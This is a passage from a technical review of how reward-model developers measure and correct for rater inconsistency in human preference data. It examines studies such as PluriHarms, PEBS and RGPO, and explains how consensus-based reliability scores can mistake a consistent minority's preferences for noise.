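On the other four pairs, 7.9% of observations scored the prompt judged less harmful more than 15 points above the one judged more harmful. One rater gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. A single researcher decided which prompt in each pair was more harmful, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree.

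They also surveyed 15 people using two pairs of reworded harm prompts. About 13% of participants changed a score by at least 15 points. However, the average shift between the two versions of a prompt was 17.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with so few people making large changes.

### The test of demographic characteristics

To test whether some kinds of rater are less consistent, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a measure that did not depend on repeated prompts. They used three AI models to sort the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as child harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three models agreed. Then, for each rater $a$ and each theme $t$ with at least five prompts, they calculated an inconsistency ratio:

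$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}_a^{\text{rand}}(t)]}$$

The numerator is the variance of the rater's scores within the theme. The denominator is the average variance in random sets of the same size, drawn from all of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores within a theme are no more alike than their scores for randomly chosen prompts. A ratio well below 1 means they are more alike, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of stable preferences.

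A mixed-effects model of 2,216 of these ratios, from 97 raters, used 14 demographic, behavioural and psychological predictors and had an intercept of 0.866. The table shows the estimates for seven of the predictors, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| Predictor | Effect on ratio | Standard error | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.044 | 0.024 | −0.003 to 0.091 |
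| Black | 0.031 | 0.039 | −0.045 to 0.107 |
| White | −0.029 | 0.030 | −0.088 to 0.030 |
| LGBTQ | 0.033 | 0.037 | −0.040 to 0.106 |
| Age | 0.000 | 0.001 | −0.002 to 0.002 |
| Education | 0.008 | 0.009 | −0.010 to 0.026 |
| Political affiliation | −0.015 | 0.012 | −0.039 to 0.009 |

No predictor had an effect clearly different from zero, including the seven that the table leaves out, though gender came closest. After accounting for the predictors, the remaining variance was 0.008 between raters, 0.036 between themes and 0.026 residual. Themes therefore accounted for about half of the remaining variance, and differences between raters for only 11%.

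Ghafouri and colleagues report a similar pattern in PRISM. They conclude that inconsistency is not specific to particular demographic groups. They accept that small effects are possible but say their results rule out simple ways for developers to screen for inconsistency using raters' characteristics.

### How the test could miss a noisier group

Dividing by each rater's own baseline prevents people who use more of the scale from looking inconsistent. But noise raises the variance of all of a rater's scores, so it increases both the numerator and the denominator, and much of its effect cancels.

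Suppose a rater's scores have a total variance of 1,000, of which 130 comes from differences between themes, 570 from real differences between prompts within a theme, and 300 from occasion noise. The ratio of within-theme variance to total variance is then (570 + 300)/1,000 = 0.87, close to the intercept in the model. For a second rater with the same opinions and twice the noise, the ratio is (570 + 600)/1,300 = 0.90. Given the standard error reported for gender, a difference between groups must be about 0.047 to be significant at the 5% level, but a group with twice the noise would differ by only 0.03.

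The ratio is also high for people who make no errors. If the rater in this example always gave the same score to the same prompt, the noise would be zero and the ratio would still be 570/700 = 0.81. The prompts within a theme differ in severity by design, so a careful rater should score them differently. The ratio mainly reflects whether people judge by topic or by severity. Someone who gives 90 to every prompt about privacy, even the harmless ones, would have a very low ratio for that theme.

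This may also explain why themes account for so much of the variance. Everyone scored the same prompts, so a theme that contains both mild and severe requests will have a high ratio for most raters.

The intervals also allow for fairly large differences. For gender, the interval extends to 0.091, which is about a tenth of the intercept. Raters differ little on this measure, so 0.091 is slightly more than the standard deviation between them, 0.089 (the square root of 0.008). The estimated gender difference is half that standard deviation. In the example above, a rise of 0.044 would require 2.7 times as much noise.

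The result for age is similarly imprecise. If age is in years in the model, as the small standard error suggests, the interval allows for a difference of about 0.06 in either direction between people whose ages differ by 30 years.

These results don't show that women or any other group were noisier. The ratio could differ for reasons unrelated to noise, and with 14 predictors, at least one is quite likely to come this close to significance by chance.

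PluriHarms could support a better test because every rater scored every prompt. An analyst could fit the model from the section on group-dependent variances, with a group-by-item term and a separate residual variance for each rater. With about 50 men and 50 women, and raters who vary as much as the section on sample sizes assumed, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a variance ratio of 1.4 between the two groups. It could not separate individual taste from occasion noise.

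### Inconsistency and lower harm scores

Raters with higher inconsistency ratios tended to give lower harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65. Raters below the median ratio gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than those above it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not just random error, because inconsistent raters are more permissive.

The limits of the scale could produce some of this link. Suppose two raters never change their minds and agree about how the prompts compare, but one is stricter. The lenient rater scores five prompts about child harm at 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100, and five milder prompts about workplace rules at 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60. The strict rater scores each prompt 30 points higher, up to the scale's maximum of 100.

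| | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| Child harm scores | 40, 55, 70, 85, 100 | 70, 85, 100, 100, 100 |
| Workplace scores | 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 | 30, 45, 60, 75, 90 |
| Ratio for child harm | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Ratio for workplace | 0.60 | 0.94 |

The strict rater looks far more consistent on child harm only because three of the scores are at the top of the scale. On the milder theme, the strict rater looks less consistent because the baseline variance has shrunk. The overall effect depends on how many themes consist mainly of severe prompts. The themes are categories of harm, and a severe prompt may belong to several of them, so the scale could plausibly account for part of the correlation. Recalculating the correlation with only prompts that most people score near the middle would help show how much.

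Careless answers could also contribute. Random slider positions average about 50, so carelessness would lower a rater's average harm score if careful raters average above 50.

*PluriHarms* found lower harm scores among men, more educated raters and more liberal raters. Since higher harm scores go with lower ratios, women's ratios should have been slightly lower than men's, but the estimate for women was higher. Adjusting for each rater's average harm score might therefore increase the estimated gender difference.

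According to the paper's main text, filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix gives smaller figures. In the simulation reported there, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as "harmful". Compared with using all raters, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11.

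Filtering out the inconsistent raters therefore changed 17 of 150 verdicts, or 11.3%. This filter removed half of all raters. The headline figure of 18.7%, or 28 of 150, seems to include another 11 changes that came from keeping only the inconsistent raters.

Some of the 17 changes would probably happen with any smaller pool of raters. If 55% of people consider a prompt harmful, two random panels of five will reach different verdicts 48% of the time. Repeating the simulation with randomly chosen halves would show how many changes are due to chance.

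### Demographics and scoring habits in PRISM

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested whether demographics predict how individual PRISM participants use the scale. The main purpose of the work was to adjust a reward model's output to each rater. For rater $j$ and response $i$, the model is

$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\, \hat{r}(x_{ji}) + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji}$$

Here $\hat{r}(x_{ji})$ is the reward model's output for the response and $s_{ji}$ is the rater's score. The offset $\beta_j$ is the score the rater gives to a response with a reward of zero, so it measures generosity. The slope $\alpha_j$ is how much the rater's score rises when the reward rises by one.

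Raj compared the fitted offsets and slopes across age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. After a Bonferroni correction, only the link between gender and offset remained significant. Gender explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets, which corresponds to a gap of about three points between men and women on the 100-point scale if the sample has about as many men as women.

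Even this gap may reflect the topics people chose rather than how generously they rated. Men and women in PRISM wrote their own prompts, and Kirk and colleagues found some differences in topic between groups. If the reward model underrates good answers on a topic that one gender raises more often, that gender will seem more generous.

Raj's analysis does not test whether one group is noisier, because noise is part of the residual $\varepsilon_{ji}$, which has the same variance for every rater in the model. Two raters could both have an offset of 50 and a slope of 10 even if one were much noisier, with scores typically within 30 points of the line rather than within 10.

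A low slope probably means that the rater uses a narrow range of scores or has preferences that the reward model's scores do not reflect. It does not indicate noise, because random error in the rater's scores makes the slope harder to estimate but does not lower it on average. The rationality parameter in a choice model, by contrast, falls as noise increases.

An analyst could extend this work by calculating the spread of each participant's scores around their own line and comparing it between groups. That spread would also reflect any stable tastes that the reward model fails to predict, and how well the model handles the topics each group chose.

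### Asking the same people again

Planned repeats avoid most of these problems, but the recent studies that use them are small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw questions from their own ChatGPT histories and chose between an answer that drew on a stored profile of them and one that did not. Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

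| First choice | Preferred the same answer again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If every pair were equally difficult and nobody chose a tie, 68% would mean that each person picked their usual favourite about 80% of the time. But participants could call the answers "about the same", so some of the remaining 32% may have changed to a tie rather than to the other answer.

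The researchers evaluated their models only on the 291 "much better" choices because the weaker ones seemed inconsistent. Weaker preferences should change more often, but this study provides only limited evidence that they do. The gap of 15 percentage points has an interval from about −7 to 37, even if all 75 comparisons are treated as independent. Ten people are also far too few to compare subgroups.

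Repeated ratings measure a rater's consistency only if the question stays the same. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had eight people rate 90 pairs of AI responses in two rounds. The first round asked how similar the responses were overall, and the second asked separately about their meaning and form. A person's answers could therefore differ between rounds because the question changed or because they changed their mind.

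Ghafouri and colleagues propose building repeats into ordinary labelling work. In the cheapest version, each rater sees 5% to 8% of their items again, in a later session if possible and otherwise after at least 20 other items. The repeats are a random sample from each type of content. For a job of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

They offer two more demanding versions. The first adds reworded copies of 10% to 15% of the items to detect sensitivity to wording. The second has the same raters redo 20% to 30% of the items after one or two weeks. It also adds interviews and tests of whether different groups interpret the criteria the same way, which repeated ratings alone cannot show.

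The cheapest version suits projects where a few people each label many items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. At these rates, each person would have to label roughly 190 to 400 items. A PRISM participant, with about 46 scores, would repeat only two to four of them. Even 20 repeats give only a rough idea of one person's reliability. A rater who gives the same answer on 74% of repeated items, about the rate that Abercrombie and colleagues found, could have a true rate from 55% to 93%.

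Comparisons between groups pool the repeats from all raters in each group, so the estimate for each person can be imprecise. But they need many raters, who will usually label fewer items each, so a larger share of those items has to be repeated. The design recommended in the section on sample sizes has 60 raters per group, each scoring 40 items and repeating 10 of them. If each rater repeated only three of the 40 items, or about 8%, the chance of detecting a 50% difference in occasion noise would fall from about 80% to 56%.

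## Using reliability estimates to train reward models

Developers can use estimates of each rater's reliability to give some labels more weight in training, correct for how each rater uses the scale, or decide whom to ask next. Recent papers have tried each of these uses and found mostly modest gains. None of their methods tests whether raters give the same answer when asked again, so the methods that score raters against a shared standard can misclassify unusual preferences as noise.

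### Weighting labels by estimated reliability

The weighting method goes back to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which estimates how often people make errors in patient records when nobody knows the right answer. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer when a particular answer is true. The method uses these matrices to estimate how probable each answer is for each item, then updates the matrices by comparing each rater's labels with those probabilities. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

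Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this to preference labels and call the result Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). The possible answers are that response A is better, that B is better, or a tie. If $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that rater $j$ answers $k$ when the true answer is $t$, and $\pi_t$ is how common $t$ is overall, the two steps are

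$$\gamma_{it} \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}} \qquad\qquad C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbb{1}(y_{ij}=k)}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the rater's label for pair $i$, and $\gamma_{it}$ is the estimated probability that $t$ is the true answer. A rater's reliability score is their probability of answering correctly, averaged over the three possible true answers. RGPO uses the most probable answer as each pair's label and drops pairs labeled as ties.

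Each remaining pair gets a weight in training. RGPO leaves out tie votes, weights the other votes by their raters' reliability, and calculates the entropy $H$ of the split, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even one. The weight is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh\!\left(\frac{1-H}{\lambda}\right)+1\right]$$

With the default $\lambda$ of 1, it ranges only from 0.50 for an evenly split pair to 0.88 for a unanimous one.

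Huang and colleagues tested RGPO with direct preference optimization (DPO) and two of its variants. DPO trains the language model directly on chosen and rejected responses, without a reward model. The table shows the DPO results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs labelled by 227 people. The figures are win rates against older GPT-4 models on two automatic benchmarks, the first of which adjusts for response length.

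| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with equal votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Inferred labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both (RGPO) | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Across all models, datasets and benchmarks, RGPO had the higher win rate in 32 of 36 comparisons, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. The largest gains came with a variant called SimPO, where RGPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 73.1% to 80.1%. Some large gains partly reversed a drop caused by training. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, unadjusted SimPO cut Llama's win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, and RGPO brought it back to 25.6%.

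These gains may have little to do with knowing which raters are reliable. The weights alone barely helped, and most of the improvement came from the inferred labels, which turned many more pairs into ties. On MultiPref, the share of ties rose from 12% to 29%, so RGPO trained on about a fifth fewer pairs. RGPO also helped on HelpSteer2, which does not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the record as a stand-in for a person. Dropping the same number of pairs with split votes, regardless of who cast them, would show how much the reliability scores add. Their comparison removed only the 4% of labels that raters had marked as unsure or guessed.

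The mean reliability score on MultiPref was 0.646, with most raters between 0.5 and 0.8. This does not mean raters were right 64.6% of the time. A rater who always picked the better response but never declared a tie would score (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67, and one who answered at random would score 0.33. A group that avoids ties would therefore look less reliable even if its members never preferred the worse response.

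A few raters scored below 0.4, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to sparse data. Suppose a rater is right 65% of the time and labels only six pairs, two for each true answer. Even if the true answers are known, the rater has about a 12% chance of scoring below 0.4. After 60 labels, such a low score is very rare. If members of a small group also label fewer pairs each, more of them will have very low scores by chance.

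### Correcting for how each rater uses the scale

PEBS, the method Raj developed, uses the lines described in the previous section, which convert a reward into each rater's score. It first fits each rater's offset and slope separately, then pulls both towards the average for all raters. This is called shrinkage. The weight on a rater's own estimate is

$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

where $\tau^2$ is how much the true values vary between raters and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. In the PRISM feedback data, the offsets have a variance of about 116 and the scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 23.5. A rater's own offset therefore gets a weight of about 0.51 after five ratings and 0.91 after 46.

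Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants with at least six ratings each, predicting scores that the fitting had not used.

| Method | Typical error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Reward model's output, uncorrected | 27.1 |
| One line for everyone | 25.5 |
| Separate line for each rater | 23.7 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.3 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with a single line for all raters, and by 5.88% in a harder test that held out whole conversations. Most of the benefit comes from knowing how generously each person rates, since shrinking only the offsets reduces the error by 7.46%. Predictions improved for 71.9% of raters and got worse for the rest. PEBS needs at least five ratings per person to beat the single line, while separate lines without shrinkage need about 20.

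The method failed badly with two of the language models from which Raj built reward models (the base models): the error rose by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. In these tests, five qualities scored in HelpSteer2, such as coherence and verbosity, took the place of human raters. Raj had trained both reward models only on coherence, and they gave nearly the same output for many responses, which makes a slope hard to estimate. Raj does not claim that this caused the failure. When Raj trained the same base models on verbosity instead, the error on coherence fell by more than 40%.

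PEBS cannot change which of two responses a rater is predicted to prefer. If the slope is positive, then

$$\alpha_j r_A + \beta_j > \alpha_j r_B + \beta_j \quad\text{exactly when}\quad r_A > r_B$$

The share of correctly predicted pairs was therefore 68.34% both with and without shrinkage, but the slope changes how confident the prediction is. The standard training loss for reward models, which penalises confident mistakes, fell by 5.7% on held-out pairs. A minority of raters accounted for most of that reduction.

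Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel pairs and train new models. Pair accuracy rose by 8.8 points for one model and 12.9 for another. If each pair was relabelled with its own rater's line, the uncorrected rewards would have produced the same labels, so the gain would come from relabelling rather than from the correction.

PEBS does not penalise raters for disagreeing with others, but it treats those with few ratings as more average. Raj therefore recommends checking the effect on minority raters. The method also assumes that every rater's scores scatter equally, so it gives a careful rater's offset the same weight as a careless one's after the same number of ratings. If raters do differ in noise, accounting for this could improve the method. With ten ratings each, the weight on a rater's own offset should be about 0.92 if their scores scatter by 10 points and 0.56 if they scatter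 by 30.

### Choosing whom to ask

Labels cost money, so a developer may want to send each pair to the rater whose answer would improve the reward model most. Liu and colleagues' dual active learning method chooses the pair and the rater together. It relies on their choice model, in which each rater has a separate rationality parameter $b$ for each topic.

After every label, or batch of labels, the method updates the reward estimates and scores each possible combination of pair and rater by

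$$b^2\,p(1-p)\; z^\top H^{-1} z$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the rater chooses the first response, $z$ is the difference between the two responses' features, and $H$ measures the information collected so far. The last part of the formula is large when the existing labels provide little information about that kind of difference. Picking the highest score shrinks the joint confidence region for the reward model's weights as much as possible.

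Liu and colleagues prove that the most rational rater is not always the most informative. The table gives the value of $b^2p(1-p)$ for different raters.

| b | Reward gap of 1 | Reward gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

When one response is much better than the other, a very rational rater will almost always pick it, so their choices tell us little about how large the gap is. A less rational rater sometimes picks the worse response, and we can estimate the size of the gap from how often that happens.

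For the test on PRISM, Liu and colleagues sorted the raters into 14 clusters and the prompts into 22 topics, which gives 308 values of $b$. They then selected 5,000 labels, trained a reward model on them, and used it to pick the best of two to four responses to each prompt. With batches of 50 labels, the chosen responses had an average human score of 69.7 out of 100, compared with 68.7 when both pairs and raters were selected at random. With batches of 100, the averages were 69.8 and 69.3. Choosing only the raters gave 69.3 with batches of 50 and 69.1 with batches of 100, the latter slightly worse than random selection.

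PRISM is an awkward dataset for this test. Participants wrote their own prompts, so there is no record of how another cluster would have judged the same pair. The budget of 5,000 also excludes the existing preference labels used to estimate $b$. To fix the scale, Liu and colleagues set $b$ to 1 for every cluster on the first topic, although one such constraint would have been enough for the whole model. Setting all 14 values assumes that the clusters are equally rational on that topic, so the estimates cannot properly describe a cluster that is noisier on every topic.

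In simulations, the method still worked when they added random errors to the values of $b$. But those errors were unrelated to the raters' preferences, unlike the error in the next example.

### A consistent minority that looks unreliable

Suppose 80% of raters prefer the same response in every pair. The other 20% agree with them on 70% of pairs and prefer the opposite response on the remaining 30%. A method that scores raters by how often they agree with the consensus gives the majority 1.00 and the minority 0.70, even though no rater in either group makes a mistake or changes an answer.

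Huang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They write that the inferred label is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer" and describe it as a statistical estimator that combines conflicting labels. A summary of the votes ought to reflect how the votes divide, but the Dawid-Skene calculation does not do this. Take a disputed pair judged by one member of the majority and four of the minority, and for simplicity leave out ties. If the majority's estimated accuracy is 0.98, to allow for an occasional slip, the log-odds in favour of the majority's answer are

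$$\ln\frac{0.98}{0.02} - 4\ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} = 3.89 - 3.39 = 0.50$$

The method therefore gives the majority's answer a probability of 62%, and one rater outvotes four. The label summarises, at most, the views of the raters whom the method already estimates to be reliable.

The harm comes mainly from the choice of label, and the weights add much less. A disputed pair judged by four majority raters and one minority rater gets a training weight of 0.64 with equal votes, and the reliability scores raise this to 0.69. RGPO also allows ties, so it might drop some disputed pairs instead of training the model on the majority's answer. That would harm the minority less, but the model would still not learn the minority's preferences.

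In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated almost the same situation. They created 150 raters, split 80 to 20, and gave each of 500 items five labels, some of them random. As the share of divisive items grew, Dawid-Skene and four other standard methods, including majority vote, remained accurate about the majority's views but became less accurate about the minority's.

The NUTMEG method infers a separate true label for each group and scores raters against their own group. It recovered most of the minority's views with little loss for the majority. Its estimates of how careful each rater was correlated at 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes one true label for everyone. NUTMEG needs to know which group each rater belongs to, and it assumes that everyone in a group shares the same view. If a group is actually divided, the raters who hold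 its less common view will look careless.

Real preference data also contain much disagreement that is not error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the two datasets that Huang and colleagues later used. Raters had clearly opposing preferences on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In samples of these pairs, the researchers listed errors in the responses as a cause of disagreement in only 14% of MultiPref cases and 24% of HelpSteer2 cases. They more often listed differences in length, format and taste, or an unclear prompt. These causes are the researchers' own interpretations, and raters may still have been careless on pairs whose responses differ in length. Still, it is hard to treat most of the disagreement in these datasets as noise.

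Dual active learning could make the problem worse over time, because a consistent minority gets a low apparent $b$ when the reward model has learned the majority's preferences. In the 80-to-20 example, with a true $b$ of 1 for everyone and reward gaps of 1, the minority's apparent $b$ would be 0.37, which would make their labels seem to carry about a sixth as much information as the majority's. The method would seldom select them as labelers, so the reward model would get little data on where their preferences differ from the majority's.

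### What shrinkage and repeated labels would change

Several methods use shrinkage to deal with sparse data in Dawid-Skene estimation. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes models that group raters into communities and smooth each rater's confusion matrix towards their community's. According to *Online Label Aggregation* (2018), one such model outperforms its counterpart without communities when labels are sparse. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) proposes a hybrid model to reduce overfitting to sparse data.

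Shrinkage makes the scores less erratic but doesn't remove the penalty for disagreeing with the consensus. Suppose the average score is 0.94 across all raters and 0.70 in a minority group, and a rater from that group has, by bad luck, matched the consensus on only five of ten pairs. If the method weights this record and the average equally, shrinking towards the overall average gives the rater 0.72, and shrinking towards the group average gives 0.60. Shrinking towards the group average would also start a newcomer from the minority at 0.70 before they had labelled anything.

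Shrinking the estimate of each group's view of a response toward the common view is more useful. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the difference between the minority's view and the common view has a variance of 200 across responses, and that single scores have a residual variance of 300. With one minority rating, the estimate of the minority's view should move 200/(200 + 300) = 40% of the way from the common view to that rating. With five ratings, it should move 77% of the way to their average. The minority's preferences then count for more as the evidence for them grows, and nobody's reliability score depends on agreeing with another group.

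Repeated labels would change the result. In the 80-to-20 example, everyone gives the same answer twice, so both groups score 1.00. If everyone made independent mistakes on 10% of pairs, both groups would repeat their answers 82% of the time. However, a rater who always picks the longer response would also score 1.00.

Asking raters to review their own work is another way to separate errors from settled views. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people judged how the two sentences in each of 500 pairs relate and explained their answers. They later checked their own explanations and one another's. After raters withdrew the labels they no longer supported, an average of 1.50 different labels per item remained, which fell to 1.28 after the other raters' checks. Chew and colleagues analysed these judgements and found that some pairs of raters consistently agreed or disagreed with each other, which makes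 it harder to defend a single true label for everyone.

### When a noise difference justifies weights

Reliability weights make the most sense when there is a right answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five expert and seven mediocre raters labelling products whose true categories were known. With three labels per product, Dawid-Skene found the right category 88.7% of the time, compared with 85.4% for a majority vote. A simpler vote weighted by reliability did no better than the majority vote, because no rater was worse than chance and everyone received the maximum weight. Among preference labels, judgments about factual errors and broken code come closest to having a right answer.

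For matters of taste, even a real difference in noise between groups is a weak reason to weight their scores differently. Suppose two groups each give one score to a response, with residual variances of 300 and 450, and the developer wants both groups to count equally. A plain average of the two scores has a variance of 187.5. The most precise weights, 60% for the less noisy group and 40% for the other, reduce the variance by only 4%, to 180.

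Those weights also move the result towards the less noisy group. If the difference between the groups' views has a variance of 200, this adds an average squared error of 0.1² × 200 = 2. With more ratings, the weights reduce the variance by less, but this error stays the same. With four ratings from each group, the reduction is 7.5/4 = 1.9, so the weights already add more error than they remove. If one group had three times the noise of the other, the weights would cut the variance by a quarter, but the error from favouring one group would cancel that reduction at six ratings per group.

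Before weighting labels by reliability, a developer should have repeated labels that show a large difference in noise between groups, and evidence that the groups have similar preferences. The weights should be based on each rater's own consistency, since this can overlap heavily between groups. Dropping the less consistent raters is a cruder form of weighting, and it changed 17 of 150 majority verdicts in the harm ratings from the previous section.

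If the groups want different things, the developer can collect more labels from the noisier one. With residual variances of 300 and 450, using 50% more raters from the second group than from the first makes the two groups' averages equally precise, while both groups keep equal weight in the result.
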